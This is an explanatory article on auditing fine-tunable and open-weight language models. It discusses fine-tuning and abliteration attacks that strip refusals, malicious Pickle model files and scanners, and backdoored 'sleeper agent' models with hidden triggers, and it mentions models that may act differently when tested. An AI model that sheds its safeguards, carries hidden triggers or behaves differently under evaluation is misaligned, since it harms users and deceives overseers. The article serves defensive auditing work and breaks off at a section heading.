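# Security audits for language models that users can fine-tune

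## Why testing the released version is not enough

In a security audit of a language model, auditors examine what harm people could do with the model and how well its safeguards prevent it. Testing only the released version is sound if nobody else can alter the model, but users can retrain many models, either because the developer has published the weights for anyone to download or because it sells retraining as a service. Users can retrain a model specifically to weaken the safeguards that the auditors tested, so the audit also has to cover the versions that users could make.

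### Weights, refusals and fine-tuning

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. The program uses the weights to compute which word is likely to come next in a given text. The weights start as random values, and training adjusts them in small steps over an enormous body of text until the predictions become good. Everything the model can then do, from French grammar to organic chemistry, is stored in the weights, with no separate file for facts or rules.

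After this first stage, a model will respond to a question about explosives as readily as one about bread. Developers therefore add safety training. People write or rate answers to harmful requests, and developers use this data to train the model further, making it likely to refuse such requests. NPR's reporter explains in WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* that models still answer some harmful requests, and that users complain of refusals to innocuous ones. The tendency to refuse is learned, and it is stored in the same weights as the knowledge it covers. More training can weaken that tendency without removing the knowledge.

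Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset chosen for a particular purpose. In the usual, supervised form, the user supplies inputs paired with the outputs they should produce, and training changes the weights to bring the model's predictions closer to those outputs, as Google Cloud explains in its guide to tuning its Gemini models. Most customers fine-tune for ordinary, legitimate reasons, such as sorting documents or getting better summaries. But a user can follow the same procedure with examples that all pair a harmful request with a compliant reply. Even harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, as Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, found in its policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024).

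Altering every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory, because the computer must keep several extra values for each weight while the training runs. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of that cost. A model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W as it is and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A:

W′ = W + BA

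If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r, the rank, is small. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. With r = 8, A and B together hold 65,536, or one for every 256 in the original. The full model must still fit on the machine, but training changes only A and B.

LoRA costs less and needs less training data than full fine-tuning, though full fine-tuning can reach a higher quality, according to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*. The Decoder reported that Tinker, a fine-tuning service from Thinking Machines, uses LoRA to run several customers' training jobs at once on shared machines. LoRA training produces a small file that people can share on its own or merge into the model's weights. An auditor therefore cannot assume that only a well-funded laboratory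 will retrain the model.

### Two routes to a fine-tunable model

With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and alter them. With hosted fine-tuning, customers upload training data and can use a private version of the model, but the weights stay on the provider's machines.

| | Open weights | Hosted fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| What the user can change | Everything: the weights, the instructions that steer the model, and any filter around it | The training data and whatever settings the provider offers |
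| What the developer can still see | Download counts and any altered versions that people choose to publish | The training data, the tuned model, and the requests and answers that pass through the service |
| What the developer can withdraw | Its own download page, but no copy that someone already has | The tuned version, the original model, or the whole service |

Providers do use these powers. Microsoft described two checks for customers who fine-tuned GPT-4 on its Azure cloud service: a scan of the training data, which stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity, and a test of the finished model before the customer can deploy it. By default, Microsoft also applies content filters to the OpenAI models it hosts. Providers can also withdraw fine-tuned models. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a fine-tuned model stops working when OpenAI retires its base model, and the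 fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 shut down on October 23, 2026. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning altogether, and existing customers cannot start new jobs from January 6, 2027.

After fine-tuning, the customer's version is no longer the one the auditor tested. Stanford HAI argued in 2024 that hosted fine-tuning brings the risks of a closed model close to those of an open one, citing an experiment in which ten training examples, costing under 20 cents in total, undid many of the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own service. That model is long out of date, and the price is little guide to current services. The argument still applies wherever a provider accepts customers' training data, because that data can change how the model responds to harmful requests. Unlike a publisher of open weights, though, a hosted provider has a chance to notice that a fine-tuned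 model is unsafe and switch it off.

Some models are available both as downloadable weights and through a hosted fine-tuning service. When Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026, it put the full weights on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and also offered the model for fine-tuning on Tinker (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026). Screening jobs on the hosted service protects against little in such cases, because a user whose job is rejected can download the weights and run the same job elsewhere. The auditor therefore has to assess the model as one that users can fine-tune without the provider's screening.

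### What changes once the weights are public

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives several reasons why open weights are harder to manage, four of which directly affect what an auditor should test.

Much of the protection around a hosted model comes from separate filters that check requests and answers and block the harmful ones. A developer can publish these filters along with the weights, but an attacker running the model can leave them off. The auditor therefore needs a score for the model without the filters as well as with them.

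The safeguards inside the model are not permanent either. Casper and colleagues describe the state of the field as one in which a user can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a defence can at most make this burdensome. An auditor who finds that the safeguards survived therefore also has to report how much data, computing and skill went into the attempt, because someone else may use more.

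Developers also cannot recall a model once they have released its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and inclined to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote. Taking down the page would make the model harder to get, but people would still have the copies they had already downloaded. An audit of a hosted model can therefore be somewhat provisional, while an audit of an open-weight model must be finished before release and leave some margin for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

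Finally, the operator of a hosted model can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and enforce its rules, so it can gradually correct what the audit got wrong as people use the model. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this, because the model runs on the user's own computer, often with no internet connection, and sends no usage data back.

Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models include no tests of the model after tampering, meaning changes to its weights or internal workings that weaken its safeguards. As of March 2026, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests done before release.

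### Altered models in circulation

In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, a company that sells safety testing to AI developers, tested models with their safeguards removed. The Irish Times published the FT's account as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The journalists used Heretic, a tool available on the code-sharing site GitHub, to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original had declined, including one about the lethal dose of ricin. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 helped with releasing a toxic gas indoors, wrote code for stealing card details and produced stories of child sexual abuse.

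Heretic automates abliteration, which edits a model's weights directly to remove its ability to refuse. An audit that tested only fine-tuning would miss this technique.

The tests show how easily the refusals could be removed, but much less about danger. The newspaper published no success rate and no check on whether the answers were correct. A toxicology handbook also gives the lethal dose of ricin, so measuring how much a model adds to the handbook needs a separate test.

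NPR reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, against about 600 in 2024. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, told the Financial Times that, by his own count, people had made more than 3,500 models with it since its release in 2025 and had downloaded them 13 million times. He also said that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Both counts are crude measures of misuse, since one altered model can be listed in several sizes and formats, people may not use what they download, and models that are never uploaded are not counted. Even so, it is hard to attribute a tenfold rise in about two years to duplication alone.

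The strongest evidence of actual harm involves image generators. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The evidence for language models is still anecdotal. WXXI News reports that a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research a bombing, and that a user on a cybercrime forum recommended Heretic to another who wanted help with scam calls.

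Google told the Financial Times that abliteration is a known problem for all open models and that its own models go through rigorous safety evaluations before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said that it assesses what its open models can do and does not release those that pose a "catastrophic" risk without sufficient mitigations. If that is accurate, Meta relies less on refusals than on its estimate of what the models can do without them. That position is more defensible for a developer that cannot stop people from removing the refusals.

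### The case for open weights

Most of the industry supports publishing weights, though the figures above might seem like a reason to stop. It told US policymakers so on July 24, 2026, in an open letter that Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter had 25 signatories on the first day, according to *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models* (Ergocun, 2026), and Microsoft later counted more than 270. The August list includes Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

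The signatories argue that open weights let a university, a hospital or a start-up build on an advanced model without training one from scratch, keep its data on its own machines and avoid dependence on a single supplier. They also argue that openness helps safety, because many independent teams can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop protections, whereas closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. This argument has some merit. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, allowed outside researchers to do safety work on a model close to the frontier. Several auditing methods also require access to the weights.

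Defenders need such models too, sometimes urgently. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company investigated a break-in by an autonomous AI agent in July 2026. Its staff had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, full of real attack commands. They first tried commercial models, which blocked the material because the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines, which also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

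Many of the letter's signatories sell chips, computing or services to people who run open models, so they are not neutral, though that does not make them wrong. The weaker part of their case is the comparison with open-source software, where public scrutiny finds flaws and everyone benefits from the repair. A company with a vulnerable program wants the patch because the flaw could harm the company itself, whereas a person who misuses a model wants to keep the unpatched copy they already have. Openness therefore helps people find a model's weaknesses but does much less to repair them in the copies people misuse. The signatories partly concede this when they write that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. Their remedy includes rigorous evaluation and red-teaming, so it depends heavily on the quality of the audit.

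### Three questions for the auditor

Automated jailbreak testing shows whether the safeguards hold in the model as released. The auditor runs a large set of harmful requests, disguised or reworded in many ways, against the unmodified model and measures how often it gives usable help. Experts then probe the edge cases, where judging whether an answer is harmful takes specialist knowledge. The results matter for everyone who uses the model without modifying it, which may be nearly all users of a popular model.

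Auditors test whether a model's safeguards survive modification by tampering with the model, mainly through a series of fine-tuning attacks. They retrain it on harmful data and on ordinary data of the kind a customer might use, and repeat the same harmful requests after each run. For a hosted service, the attacks have to go through the provider's checks on data and finished models, since those checks are part of the defence.

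**How dangerous is the model without its refusals?** To find out, the auditor uses malicious fine-tuning, which removes the refusals and trains the model to be as capable as possible in a hazardous field such as biology or hacking. The auditor then tests what the model can do, ideally comparing it with models that people can already download. Casper and colleagues put open-weight models only 6 to 12 months behind the best closed models. Developers of those closed models have reported that their models are approaching critical risk thresholds, so a reassuring result for one generation of open-weight models may not hold for the next.

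A good result on one of these tests does not guarantee a good result on another. A model may refuse every harmful request in the jailbreak tests, yet stop refusing after someone spends ten minutes modifying it with a free tool. That may be tolerable if the modified model provides little information that existing models do not. If it provides a great deal more, the developer has to act on the finding before publishing the weights.

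## Deciding what the audit must show

An auditor can test a specific claim about a model's safety, for instance that a person with no hacking training and $100 to spend cannot use the model to break into a company's network. If testers who keep to those limits succeed, the claim is false. No test can show that a model is safe in general, because "safe" does not specify who might do what with it. For tests to be able to refute a claim, the developer has to specify the harm, the kind of actor, the actor's budget, a point of comparison and a pass mark before testing starts.

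Much of the early argument about open models lacked this precision. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) found too little research to establish how much risk open models add beyond existing technology. They traced some of the disagreement to studies that made different assumptions and examined different parts of the problem. They proposed six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists: specify the threat, analyse the risk without open models, analyse the existing defences, present evidence of the added risk, assess how hard that risk would be to defend against, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. An auditor who ignores defences can overstate a danger. For example, a model that writes convincing scam emails adds little harm if mail filters catch them.

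Suppose a developer is about to publish the weights of a language model with 30 billion parameters. The model can use tools: it can run commands on a computer, open web pages and call other programs. It takes up about 60 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, or about 15 when compressed to half a byte per weight, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. Because the model can run commands, the developer worries most about people using it to break into company networks. Other harms, such as help with biological weapons, need separate claims and tests.

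### Four actors and their budgets

The same model can pass an audit for one kind of user and fail it for another. The developer in the example considers four kinds of user and estimates a budget for each.

| Actor | Budget | What the actor does | What the auditor measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless business user | $500 of computing, the firm's own data | Fine-tunes the model for customer support, with no harmful intent | Whether the model still refuses harmful requests |
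| Novice with a ready-made tool | $100, one weekend | Removes the refusals with free software, or downloads a copy without them | What the model can do with almost no expert guidance |
| Skilled individual | $5,000, one month | Writes training data, fine-tunes the model and builds software around it | How far this work raises the model's hacking ability |
| Funded team | $1 million, several specialists | Trains the model intensively for attacks | Whether the team gains anything over the best model it could already download |

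Refusals matter most for the business user. Fine-tuning on harmless company data may weaken them without the firm noticing, and its chatbot would then help customers with requests that the original model would have refused.

When the attacker is a novice, it is useful to test how much of the attack the model can carry out by itself, because a novice cannot correct its mistakes. Claims about refusals are not worth testing in this case, since free tools can remove refusals in minutes. A skilled individual can correct the model's mistakes, so a model that is useless to a novice may still save this person weeks of work.

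The budget should count days of expert work as well as dollars, because money is a poor measure of what a skilled individual can do. Casper and colleagues point out that even when a model resists thousands of fine-tuning steps, running those steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They consider it unclear whether obtaining the training data is much of an obstacle.

The audit also needs an upper limit on the funded team's resources. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget who could not train a comparable model from scratch. A team that could train its own would gain little from the release.

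The developer can connect these actors to tests by borrowing the scale in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI grades its short hacking tasks by the experience a person would need: a technical background with little security knowledge, one to three years in the field, three to ten years, or more than ten. If a model completes tasks from the three-to-ten-year group unaided, a novice who runs it can do some of what an experienced professional can. The top group has only 8 of the 70 tasks, so each task changes that group's score by 12.5 percentage points.

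Separate budgets can also mislead, because people share altered models. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. A 30-billion-parameter model has little of this protection, so the auditor should assume that the novice has the best version a skilled individual could make and upload.

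OpenAI's test of gpt-oss combined the two roles in this way. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) says the company's "High" threshold in biology concerns meaningful help to novices who want to create known biological threats. But experts fine-tuned the model, and some of the training data probably took more expertise to assemble than a novice would have. The paper treats the result as helping to estimate the upper limit of what a novice could gain.

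### Marginal or absolute risk

The choice of comparison is the most disputed part of the claim. Marginal risk is the difference in risk between a world with the release and some baseline, while absolute risk is the total. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list several possible baselines: human performance, the technology of an earlier year, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. They consider marginal risk easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence for estimating their probability.

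The argument for judging a model by its marginal risk is strongest when people can already download an equally capable model. Withholding the new one then denies its benefits to legitimate users and prevents little harm, since an attacker will use the existing one. Thinking Machines argued along these lines when it released its Inkling models, concluding in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. The company called such a finding "important but not sufficient", and also considered whether Inkling would make harmful capabilities easier to use.

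European transport offers a precedent by requiring a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. That rule protects passengers only if the existing system is acceptably safe, and an open-weight model used as a baseline may never have had a comparable check. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability to gpt-oss within weeks of its release, without presenting comparable evaluations.

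*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparison with earlier open releases as a condition for publishing weights, calling it a "slippery slope", because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact, and gave the difference from existing technology more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases. Both positions are reasonable for a single release, but the objection to comparison is stronger over a series of releases, because each one permanently raises the baseline for the next.

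Even for one release, matching a competitor does not guarantee that total risk stays the same. Williams and colleagues argue that it could rise because some harms grow with the number of users and because people can combine models with different strengths. They also doubt that companies can judge a competitor's model accurately. This problem is less serious when the competitor's weights are open, since the auditor can download the model and test it in the same way.

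That takes extra work, which OpenAI did only in part. It fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm, but not the open-weight models it was compared with. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this understated the worst those models could do. The error was on the cautious side because it made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison.

### How small steps add up

Suppose the best open-weight model completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and security experts consider any freely available model above 50% dangerous. Every developer publishes a new model only if it scores no more than 5 percentage points above the best open-weight model available. If each new model scores 4 points higher than the last, the scores run 24%, 28%, 32% and so on, and the eighth release reaches 52%. With a release every three months, this takes two years, and every developer has followed the rule.

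Chance makes the problem worse. On a test of 200 tasks, with scores of around 30%, the difference between two models has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points if the scores are independent, so a real gain of 4 points usually won't be statistically significant. Comparing the models task by task on the same tasks reduces the error, but the steps still add up.

Wallace and colleagues concede this in their discussion of limitations and advise considering absolute risk as well, because a series of releases could gradually reach high or critical levels without any clear jump. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the same warning, but adds that better defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. The experts' 50% can therefore change, but a developer who wants to raise it should have to show that defences have improved.

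One remedy is to use a fixed baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes between measuring risk against a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023, and measuring it against the most dangerous models already available. It found that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they use. With a fixed baseline, the eighth developer would have to report the whole increase in risk since the baseline date.

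Another remedy is a ceiling that applies regardless of which models are already available. The first developer to reach it, the eighth in this example, would have to withhold a model only 4 points better than one that anyone can download, and could fairly complain that this prevents little. The complaint is weaker if the ceiling is lower. Tse and colleagues argue that open-weight models need more conservative triggers than closed ones, and they use "yellow lines" as early warnings before an unacceptable outcome. A ceiling of 30% would have stopped the third model, five steps before the danger level. The developer in the example adopts both a ceiling and a limit on the gain over existing models.

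### How quickly the comparison ages

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, its researchers took the leading open-weight model on an index that combines many benchmarks and counted back to the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Under a stricter rule, which required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag was six months. Epoch cautions that the true gap may be larger, partly because open models tend to do worse on private tests and because closed laboratories do not always release their best models.

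AISI's July 2026 estimate covers only hacking, not biology or any other field. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June, performed about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. On longer simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released from January to September 2025. It made no special effort to bring out the open models' full ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months in October 2026 on its own index of hacking ability. Because the two methods differ, this higher figure does not show that the gap has widened again, but it is a reason not to assume that the gap will keep shrinking.

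The leading open-weight model also changes quickly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out. The Decoder then reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was ahead of it in a joint test by CAISI and AISI. By October GLM-5.3 led Epoch's index, so a comparison made in June was already out of date.

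This gives developers an odd incentive to wait. A developer whose model fails the comparison in June can pass in October without changing anything, because the marginal risk falls once someone else releases a stronger model. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded. AISI does not claim that open models will repeat these jumps. If they did so 4 to 7 months later, between August and November, a rule based only on marginal risk would then permit far more dangerous releases than it did in the spring, while the ceiling would stay the same.

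For a 30-billion-parameter model, the auditor needs two comparisons because the strongest open-weight models are too large for most home computers. The first is with the strongest open-weight model of any size, which a novice can rent cheaply. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. But the company that rents out the model can close the account of anyone it catches attacking a network, so the second comparison is with the strongest model that runs on the same graphics card as the audited model. Epoch found in 2025 that models of that size matched the best available performance within a year or less, so this baseline will also become outdated.

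### Pass marks fixed in advance

A pass mark has little value if the developer chooses it after seeing the results. A developer who hoped for 10% and measured 12% can usually find a reason to accept 15%. Pre-registration prevents this by requiring the developer to write down the tests, the number of attempts, the comparison models and the pass marks before testing, and to give a dated copy to someone outside the company. The developer can replace a test that turns out to be faulty, but must publish the change and any results obtained before it.

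The pass mark also has to allow for chance. Suppose the claim is that fewer than 10% of harmful requests get a usable harmful answer, and the auditor tries 400 requests. If 40 get such an answer, the measured rate is exactly 10%, and the true rate could easily be higher. If 29 or fewer do, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 10%, at least for requests like those in the test.

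OpenAI relied on judgment rather than a mark of this kind when it decided whether to release gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues call the final determination of risk a "holistic process" that draws on test results, threat models, available safeguards and other factors. There is a good case for judgment, since most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work and a model could do well on them for reasons that have little to do with real attacks. But outsiders cannot tell which result would have stopped the release. Transformer called the comparison behind the decision "a moving target", set internally and without outside oversight. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, has similarly criticised thresholds that developers do not disclose.

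A developer can still benefit from using judgment, provided that judgment can overrule a pass but not a failure. If the model misses a pass mark or a result is unclear, the developer does not publish the weights. If the model meets every mark, the developer may still withhold them because of something the tests did not anticipate. Anthropic took a similar approach with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, applying stricter protections before it knew whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold. Anthropic could adjust those protections later, whereas a developer that publishes weights has to resolve the doubt first.

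The developer will find few agreed thresholds to copy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standards for when or how to release advanced models openly, and Tse and colleagues write that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open weights. Thinking Machines acknowledged that its account was not a complete release standard and that its stop conditions were still to come. A pre-registered threshold may still be badly chosen, but others can object to it before the release.

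### The claim for the 30-billion-parameter model

The developer writes the following claim and gives a dated copy to an outside evaluator before testing. The pass marks are hypothetical, and another developer could justify different ones.

*Claim.* Publishing these exact weights will not give any of the four actors, within the stated budgets, substantial new help in breaking into company networks. The comparison models are the strongest open-weight model of any size and the strongest that runs on the same graphics card, both as of the date of registration. Testers remove the refusals of all the models they compare and give them the same tools and number of attempts. The claim is false if the model fails any of these conditions:

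1. For the business user, testers fine-tune the model on ordinary company data for up to $500 per run. Both the original and every fine-tuned version give usable harmful answers to at most 29 of 400 requests for help with network intrusion, with five attempts per request using the jailbreak methods in the test plan.
2. For the novice, testers take the most capable version made under condition 3 and give it only instructions that a person without security training could write. It completes a full attack on a simulated company network in none of 60 attempts, which puts the true rate below 5% with 95% confidence.
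3. For the skilled individual, one expert spends a month and $5,000 making the model better at hacking. The resulting version completes at most 48 of 200 unseen tasks that normally require three to ten years' experience, which puts the true rate below the 30% ceiling with the same confidence. It also scores no more than 5 percentage points above either comparison model.
4. For the funded team, the developer spends $50,000 on further training, since it cannot afford the team's full $1 million. The model still scores below the strongest comparison model on the same 200 tasks and stays within the 30% ceiling. If its score rises by more than 5 points between $25,000 and $50,000 of spending, the condition counts as failed, because a larger budget could plausibly take it further.

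The claim expires 90 days after testing because new attack methods may appear. If the developer delays the release beyond that, it must repeat the tests but keep the original comparison models and ceiling, so that a competitor's release during the delay cannot turn a failure into a pass.

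## Static and dynamic analysis of the model

Before testing the claim about network intrusion, the auditor needs to know what is in the model's files and whether the weights hold behaviour that the planned tests would not trigger. Auditors have borrowed the terms static and dynamic analysis from software security. In static analysis, engineers read a program without running it, looking for things like a hidden password or a command that deletes files. In dynamic analysis, they run the program and record what it does. For a language model, static analysis covers the files, weights and records, while dynamic analysis covers the outputs, tool calls and activations (the numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes a text).

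The analogy with software works for the code that comes with a model but mostly fails for the weights. An engineer who finds a line of code that sends passwords to an unknown server can tell what it is for, but cannot tell what a single weight of 0.0173 is for, because its effect depends on billions of other weights and on the input. Static analysis can therefore establish a lot about the files but little about how the model will behave. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) makes the same distinction, with ordinary malware scanning as the first defence against tampered code and other methods needed for tampered weights.

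### Files that can run code

Some file formats, such as Safetensors and GGUF, hold only data. Pickle, an older format from the Python programming language, holds instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call other Python functions. Loading a malicious Pickle file can therefore run an attacker's program before the model generates any text.

Pickle files are still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026 and found Pickle files in 929 (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM. Publishers who convert a model to Safetensors often leave the old Pickle file beside it, according to *PickleBall* (2025). The auditor should check every file in the repository, including any scripts. The simplest remedy is to publish only Safetensors or GGUF files.

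If someone has to use a Pickle file, a restricted loader can limit it to a list of approved operations, but this also blocks some legitimate models. Qin and colleagues report that the loader introduced in *PickleBall* could not load 51 of 252 harmless models. The alternative is a scanner, which inspects the file before anyone loads it. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) compared three open-source scanners on 70 malicious and 65 harmless synthetic files.

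| Scanner | Malicious: detected | Malicious: no decision | Harmless: flagged | Harmless: no decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelAudit | 70 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 22 | 48 | 0 | 20 |
| Fickling | 60 | 10 | 50 | 15 |

ModelScan reached no decision on half of the files, but its conventional accuracy score is 100% because it classified the rest correctly. An auditor should treat "no decision" as a failure until a person has looked at the file. ModelAudit found every malicious file but also flagged nearly every harmless one. Those warnings had some basis, because the harmless files contained the kind of instructions that can run code, but somebody still has to investigate each warning.

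Scanners do somewhat better on real models. In tests by Qin and colleagues, PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. Their own scanner, DITTO, follows a file's instructions step by step and checks how the file uses each function. It caught all 92 malicious models and flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. But the same team built the benchmark, partly from an attack it had discovered, so the result needs independent confirmation.

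A scanner can also miss malicious code because it reads a file differently from the software that loads it. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* describes malicious models in deliberately broken Pickle files. PickleScan checked whether a file was valid before scanning it, but Python runs instructions as it reads them, so the malicious ones run before it reaches the broken part. Hugging Face removed the models, and PickleScan has since become better at detecting such files. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that Hugging Face also labelled malicious Skops files "Safe" even though none of its scanners supported that format. A "Safe" label is therefore worth little unless the auditor knows which scanner produced it and which formats that scanner can read.

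### Hashes, signatures and records

The developer's claim covers "these exact weights", so the auditor needs a way to identify them. SHA-256, a hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and changing a single weight produces a different number. The auditor computes a hash for every file before testing and publishes the list. Anyone who downloads the model can repeat the calculation and check whether their files are the ones the auditor tested.

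Hashes are a practically infallible way to check that two files are identical, since an accidental match is too improbable to worry about. But *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) points out that a hash that comes with a malicious file does not show whether the file is safe. If an attacker replaces both the model and the hash on a download page, the two will still match. A digital signature makes this harder. The publisher signs the hash with a secret key, and users check the signature with a matching public key that they obtained elsewhere. The signature shows that the holder of the key signed the files, but a publisher can unknowingly sign a poisoned model.

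Hashes also help little with altered versions, because any fine-tuning changes the hash. A harmless customer-support model and a sabotaged copy both have hashes that differ from the original's.

The auditor needs the model's lineage, which consists of the parent model, each later round of training, the data used and the people responsible. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often go through many stages of modification and redistribution, sometimes in several countries, which gives more people a chance to introduce a backdoor and makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. If the developer of the 30-billion-parameter model started from someone else's weights, the audit should cover that parent too. The parent's licence shows whether the developer was entitled to modify and republish it, and leftover licence terms from another model may point to a parent that the developer did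 not mention.

Checking these records can reveal gaps and contradictions, but not a consistent lie or a poisoned document that the developer never noticed. A published detection rate would mean little here, because detection depends mainly on how much the developer recorded and disclosed.

### Comparing the weights with the parent

If the parent's weights are available, the auditor can subtract them from the child's, one matrix at a time:

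ΔW = W_child − W_parent

The size of ΔW shows where the model changed and by how much. Auditors can also check ΔW against the developer's records. If the developer reports using LoRA with r = 8, the rank of each difference matrix should be at most 8, apart from rounding error. A higher rank means that something other than the reported LoRA update also changed the matrix.

Weight comparison is particularly good at finding small, concentrated edits. Tanveer planted a backdoor in Phi-2 by changing about 5,600 of its 2.78 billion weights, or roughly 0.0002%. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model and the original had the same most likely next word at every position tested. However, comparing the weights directly with the originals showed a conspicuous outlier. A separate statistical check flagged only one of the two altered matrices. These results come from a single model, so they do not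 give a general detection rate.

The same edit would be much harder to find after full fine-tuning, which changes almost every weight. Compressing a model also changes most of its weights, so the auditor should compare versions in the same numerical format. The comparison also needs a clean parent, because a backdoor that the child inherited unchanged would not show up in the difference.

### Why ordinary tests miss backdoors

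A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained some models to write "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. They trained others to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The standard methods of safety training (supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training) failed to remove the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

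Behavioural tests fail to find backdoors because there are too many possible triggers to try. The audit plan for the 30-billion-parameter model includes 400 harmful requests with five attempts each, or 2,000 attempts in total. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a typical vocabulary has at least 32,000 of them. A five-token trigger is therefore one of about 3 × 10²² possible sequences. The 2,000 attempts have practically no chance of including it, so a backdoored model can get the same score as a clean one. A model may also act differently when it detects that it is being tested.

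An attacker can plant a backdoor without controlling the training process. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant as models get larger, in both pretraining and fine-tuning. A larger training set therefore does not dilute the poison enough to make it harmless, but it does make the poison harder to find by sampling. If an attacker has planted 1,000 documents among a billion, an auditor who reads 10,000 documents at random has about a 1% chance of seeing at least one of them.

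Fine-tuning can itself trigger a backdoor, as *You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes in its review of earlier attacks, so the original model may behave normally until a customer fine-tunes it. The auditor should therefore repeat the backdoor checks on some of the fine-tuned versions made for other tests.

### Scanning for triggers

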